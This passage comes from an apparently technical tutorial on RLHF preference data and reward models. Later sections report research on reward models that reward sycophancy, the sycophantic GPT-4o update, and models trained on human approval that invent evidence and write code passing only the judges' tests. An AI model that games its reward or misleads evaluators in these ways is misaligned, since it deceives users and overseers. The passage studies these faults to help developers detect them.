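When annotators vote separately on three possible ingredients of a reply, the result can be a reply with all three, which nobody wanted. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, describe the general case, in which voters answer yes or no to three proposals. The winning combination can receive fewer votes than any of the other seven combinations. With 13 annotators, for instance, each of the three possible pairs of ingredients could have three supporters, each single ingredient could have one, and a reply with none of the ingredients could have one. Each ingredient then wins by 7 votes to 6, although nobody wanted all three. Brams and colleagues found variants of the paradox in American federal elections and in votes in the House of Representatives.

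Whether the result is bad depends on why each annotator rejected the third ingredient. They may simply dislike it a little, whatever else the reply contains. Or they may like all three ingredients but think that a reply with all of them is too long for someone who is panicking. Here is how much each annotator might value the possible replies in the two cases:

| Reply | If they dislike one ingredient | If they dislike long replies |
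|---|---|---|
| Their own favourite pair | 2 | 2 |
| All three ingredients | 1 | 0 |
| A different pair | 0 | 1 |

The votes on ingredients are the same in both cases. But if each annotator dislikes one ingredient, the reply with all three is a good compromise, and it beats any reply with two by two votes to one. If they dislike long replies, the reply with all three loses to any reply with two by three votes to none. The developer can tell which case applies only by having annotators compare whole replies.

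Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote on combinations directly, for instance by approval voting, where they mark every combination they find acceptable. If annotators approve any reply worth at least 1 to them, the reply with all three ingredients gets three approvals in the first case and none in the second.

### Testing whether feature scores can be added

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when a sum of separate scores, one for each feature, can represent someone's preferences. The main condition is independence, which means that the choice between two items must not depend on what their shared features are. When three or more features matter, independence is enough if it holds for every group of features and preferences change smoothly. With only two features, the trade-offs between them must meet a further condition.

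A developer can test whether the value of one part of a response depends on the rest by changing what both responses in a pair share. For example, people could compare two responses that give the same correct answer, one in a confident tone and one in a hedged tone, and then compare them again with the same wrong answer in both. If people choose the confident response the first time and the hedged one the second time, no sum of a tone score and an accuracy score can fit both choices, because the first requires confidence to score higher than hedging and the second requires the reverse.

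With 100 people per version, it would be a clear reversal if 70% chose confidence when the answer was correct and 35% chose it when the answer was wrong, since each share is at least three standard errors from an even split. Finding no reversal would be weaker evidence, because the choice might change with some other shared part that nobody tried.

If scores are added inside the Bradley–Terry formula, the shared part cancels out of the score difference. The same percentage of people should then prefer confidence whatever the shared part is, which is a stricter requirement than a stable order. If 80% prefer it with one shared part and 60% with another, the estimated gap falls from 1.39 to 0.41. But a drop towards 50% can also happen because a long shared passage tired people and made them guess, so it is weaker evidence than a reversal that the value of confidence depends on the rest.

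Failing this test doesn't mean that preferences form a cycle. Someone can consistently rank the four responses as confident and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. One score per whole response represents this perfectly. (Several features can also cause cycles, as Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, when a different one decides each comparison.)

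### Asking a judge to ignore everything else

Several recent methods have AI judges compare responses on one feature at a time. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses separate questions for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness and coherence. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instructs the judge to apply one criterion and ignore overall quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) forbids the judge from considering even correctness unless the criterion mentions it.

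Such instructions make clear what a score should measure. They work best for features that can be judged separately from the rest of the response, such as the number of sources it cites. Helpfulness is harder to separate from accuracy, because a wrong answer to a medical question doesn't help anyone. Under the instructions in *Omni-Reward*, judges may also choose a tie but should avoid one where possible. When two responses don't differ on the named criterion, this encourages judges to guess or to choose based on the overall impression they were supposed to ignore.

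Isolating a feature also doesn't determine how to combine the scores. If each criterion in the museum curator's rubric is worth one point, a lively list of five invented artefacts earns points for having five items and for its engaging language, even though it is useless. A rubric can avoid this by giving no points when the facts are wrong, but then the score is no longer a simple sum.

### The same in what respect?

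Same-or-different judgements have similar problems. Suppose the loan applicants Alice and Bob have each missed one payment and spent six months out of work. Alice missed hers while she was unemployed, and Bob missed his while earning a full salary. They look identical on a list of separate features, but someone might reasonably say they deserve different treatment because of how the two facts combine.

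Voting on each respect separately can also hide the fact that every annotator sees a difference. Suppose three annotators compare two responses for content, tone and level of detail. One sees a difference only in content, another only in tone, and the third only in level of detail. The majority label for each respect is then "same", by two votes to one. But all three annotators would say no if asked whether the responses match in every respect.

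An annotator can't say whether two things are the same without knowing in which respect to compare them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means very little until someone specifies how they are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may notice the suitcases' colour and shape, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them.

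If a developer mixes same-or-different labels based on different properties, chaining them can produce meaningless groups. For example, suitcases A and B may be the same colour, while B and C have the same owner. Treating both labels as must-link constraints puts A and C in one group, even though they may share neither colour nor owner.

The items on display can change the respect in which people compare them, without anyone noticing. In work published in 1977, Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, the most common answer was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common answer was Hungary. Poland had drawn attention to the political division of Europe at the time, whereas Norway drew attention to geography. The question in the robot experiments, "which two of these three are most alike?", could be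 affected in the same way. A developer should name the respect in the question, and store it and the items shown with every answer.

### What the remedies cost

Comparing whole outputs is the safest option, because annotators can take into account how the parts combine. But it is slow for long items, and the developer doesn't learn which part decided the choice. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three optional ingredients give eight combinations and ten give 1,024.

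Another option is to let the score include interactions. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $t$ is 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a hedged one, then

$$r=2c-t+2ct$$

gives 3 to the confident correct response, 2 to the hedged correct one, 0 to the hedged wrong one and −1 to the confident wrong one. That is the ranking described above, and only the last term makes it possible. Ten features have 45 such pairs, so the developer has to estimate 55 weights instead of ten, and more if three features interact. A neural reward model that reads the whole response can learn interactions without a list of them, but only if the training data include enough of the relevant combinations. If nearly all the confident responses in the data are correct, the model may learn that confidence is always good.

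A developer can find interactions directly by asking conditional questions, such as which tone is better when the answer is wrong. With ten yes-or-no features, asking about each one under both values of every other feature takes 180 kinds of question, whereas ten are enough if the features are separable. Starting with the dependence that seems most likely takes fewer questions. For example, the developer can check accuracy first, then compare tone separately among correct and incorrect answers.

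The developer can also keep the feature scores separate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a reward model that uses the same internal representation of a response to compute an overall preference score and separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The theory assumes that the overall score tends to rise with the total of the attribute scores. This is a weaker assumption than separability because the overall score doesn't have to equal the total, and can sometimes fall as the total rises, such as when a wrong answer becomes more confident.

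Scoring attributes separately requires attribute labels as well as overall preferences, and it produces several scores when reinforcement learning needs one. The developer can avoid adding the scores together by training on the overall score and using the attribute scores for diagnosis. If the overall score rises while the correctness score falls, the developer can examine those responses before continuing training.

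## Checking what the trained model has learned

Annotators can agree with each other and all be wrong, and training can then turn a small shared mistake into a large one. Suppose that a chatbot answers hard questions correctly 60% of the time, gives a wrong answer that sounds right 10% of the time, and gives an obviously wrong one the other 30%. Annotators reject the obviously wrong answers but slightly prefer the convincing ones to the correct ones, by 62% to 38%. A reward model that learns these preferences perfectly might give correct answers a score of 1, convincing wrong ones 1.5 and obviously wrong ones 0. The first section's formula for the best policy then gives:

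| | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Light training ($\beta=1$) | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| Heavy training ($\beta=5$) | 33% | 67% | Almost 0% |

Light training makes the chatbot more accurate by removing the obvious errors, but heavy training makes it much worse than it was at the start. The reward model predicts the annotators' choices as well as any model could, so testing it on more of their choices would reveal no problem.

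### Accuracy on comparisons held back from training

Developers usually start by checking whether the reward model can predict annotators' choices, since a model that can't is of little use. They hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

Disagreement between annotators limits the test accuracy a reward model can reach. The CardinalPrefs labellers agreed on 67% of pairs, which puts the maximum for any reward model between 67% and 79%, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. A test accuracy of 70% may therefore be close to the maximum, and a developer can't tell whether that score is good without knowing how often annotators agree.

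Benchmarks avoid this limit by using questions with verifiable answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on six topics, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project, described earlier, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising responses that stay on topic, but only 66.3% at checking whether responses follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". It still led the *RewardBench 2* ranking when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it for biases in *One Bias After Another*.

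The scores predict performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between their benchmark scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own base model.

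A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. The accuracy of their choices was only weakly related to the quality of the chatbots trained with them. A score that also considered whether the reasoning was sound was much more closely related to that quality, with a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3 data.

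### Pairs that differ in one respect

A developer can test whether a feature affects a reward model's score by changing that feature in a response and comparing the scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make responses longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. The language model then rewrote each altered response to undo the change, and the two rewrites were compared. Because both had been through the language model, traces of the rewriting were less likely to affect the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

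Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the majority of those people on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes, since a majority of three is sometimes wrong. But on vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On lists, the models favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the two disagreed on only about 15%. A model's strong preference for a feature is therefore evidence of a fault only if people don't share it.

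AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the altered response lost, their disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models against correct answers instead of human votes. On school mathematics, an older reward model gave higher scores to long answers, a bias that critics of RLHF have often complained about. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also gave lower scores to hedged answers. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models even scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated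 directly than when it was hedged, although the hedge should count in its favour.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
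| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Skywork's Llama model, the benchmark leader, switched to the user's wrong answer on 31% of the questions it otherwise got right. Some of this may not be sycophancy. When the user suggested the right answer, the model still switched away from it 11% of the time, so any added text seems to affect its scores.

Fein and colleagues partly repaired the simpler faults without retraining. They averaged the difference between a model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and a similar correction reduced length bias, with little or no drop in performance on *RewardBench 2*. This method didn't work for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other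 drawbacks.

### When more training makes the model worse

Tests on fixed responses can miss faults that appear only when the chatbot is trained to raise the reward model's score. In over-optimisation, that score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. It labelled comparisons, they trained smaller reward models on the labels, and they then optimised against the smaller ones. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by $K$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For picking the best of $n$ responses, $K=\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt K$, the true gain followed

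$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta'=0.25$, for example, the gain from picking the best of $n$ peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150. At $n=60{,}000$ it has fallen to 0.66, although the reward model is by then choosing from 400 times as many responses.

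Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed its prediction at $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty on distance from the starting model worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model, such as DPO, and that correcting for length didn't eliminate it.

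Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more comparisons help. In theory, the largest true gain from $M$ comparisons grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}.$$

Letting the chatbot move further from its starting point soon stops helping when there are few comparisons, and the limit on movement matters more when there are many. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the comparisons to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

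They tested this over the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, even when random errors reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. The test used 300 comparisons per prompt, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. Ordinary preference data have about one comparison per prompt, and a reward model might learn much more from the same number of comparisons.

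In both experiments, the judge that supplied the labels also defined the right answer, so neither could reveal a mistake that annotators share. A developer can at least check for over-optimisation by having people compare the chatbot's answers with those of its starting version at several points in training. With 400 comparisons, the measured win rate is usually accurate to within five percentage points. If the reward model's scores keep rising but the human win rate doesn't, more training is unlikely to help.

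### A chatbot that users liked too much

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it had new human judgements of the model, but they wrongly favoured the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

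The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which rate single responses rather than comparing two. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, but it didn't say whether that signal came from preference comparisons. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

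Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their pairwise choices between responses, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and how they used the product. Overall, these users seemed to like it. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

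The user test wasn't an independent check, because training had rewarded the chatbot for pleasing users and the test then measured whether they were pleased. Questions in which the user makes a wrong suggestion, like those of Fein and colleagues, would have measured part of the problem directly. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

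### Choosing the version that got lucky

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, let some companies test many versions of a chatbot privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing several versions of a chatbot and publishing only the top scorer can raise the published score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose that 27 equally good chatbots each get 400 votes and should win half of them. By chance, the highest scorer will usually have a win rate of about 55%. If the versions do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, and further votes on the published version will gradually remove the part due to luck. But visitors may also be voting for a style, and more votes won't correct for that.

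Companies whose chatbots appear more often receive more of Arena's prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts like Arena's, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

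Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for instance to three at a time. The same problem arises inside a company that tries dozens of training runs and keeps the one with the best test score. To find out how good that version is, the company needs a second set of comparisons that it didn't use to make the choice.

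### Answers that people can't check in time

People often can't tell whether a long answer is true. Jahan and colleagues found that coherence and completeness best predicted which long answer people preferred, while factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to compare how often people approve of the model's responses with how often those responses are right.

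Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks to check what a trained model had learned. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

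The researchers trained the story model with two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Arena comparisons. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, since the students also relied mostly on simple tests. Of the three rewards, only the Arena one was learned from preference comparisons.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
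|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more often and became more confident in wrong answers. The story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the students' own tests while failing others. The two-test reward was good by the usual standard of agreement with people. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

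Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions couldn't be answered, and that the reward models were not given the stories. The trained model could do little but guess and argue well, and in their rerun it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The original study's first author told them that the missing text was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

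They then repeated the Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy barely improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the model or the reasoning mattered as well as the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the experiment with the other reward used for stories, or the programming experiment, where the software had cut short about a third of the prompts. They accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. But Wen and colleagues' figures for stories come from a model that couldn't find the correct answers, trained with a reward model that couldn't check them, so they are poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

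### Helping the annotator

One remedy is to make judging easier by giving people more time, better tools or a critique of each answer. The story experiment suggests that more time helps. Three to five people who read without a time limit produced its answer key, while people with three minutes got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong even before the model's training. The two groups did different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of time alone. Access to the source also seems to help. Accuracy rose to 72% only when the trained model and its reward model could both read the whole story. In the Skywork project, annotators who had to check facts with a search engine helped to produce better reward models.

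The programming students could run the code and write their own tests, but they still made more mistakes judging the model's programs after it was trained than before. The reward had favoured programs that passed simple tests, which were the kind the students used. Help for annotators is most useful when it finds errors that training hasn't taught the model to hide. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, so a developer who trains on two of them can keep the others for checking.

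Critiques can also mislead annotators, because someone who can't check an answer may be unable to check the critique either. In the story experiment, the model's argument was supposed to help people decide, but after training it misled them. An AI critic may also share the faults of AI judges, such as a bias towards flattering answers. A developer can test whether critiques help by giving them to half the annotators on questions with known answers. Results for wrong critiques should be reported separately, since a critic that corrects many errors can still lead people to abandon correct verdicts.

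### Testing same-or-different constraints on new pairs

For a model trained to treat similar cases alike, the corresponding check uses new pairs that people have judged "same". The violation rate is the share of these pairs for which the model's outputs differ by more than the allowed slack. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, the constraint cut this rate from 17.9% to 3.5% and lowered balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A developer needs to measure both, because a model can avoid every violation by giving every case the same verdict.

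The test pairs should contain new people or texts, not just new combinations of those from training. A model may have learned to treat Alice and Bob alike without learning anything about other applicants. The test also needs to be fairly large. With 500 pairs, a violation rate of 3.5% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and a model with a true rate of 1% could still show no violations in 300 pairs.

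New annotators can also repeat the original annotators' mistakes when they label pairs as the same or different. If they overlook the decimal point that separates a safe prescription from a dangerous one, a model that treats the two alike will pass the check. A pharmacist should therefore review a sample of the pairs that the new annotators labelled the same.
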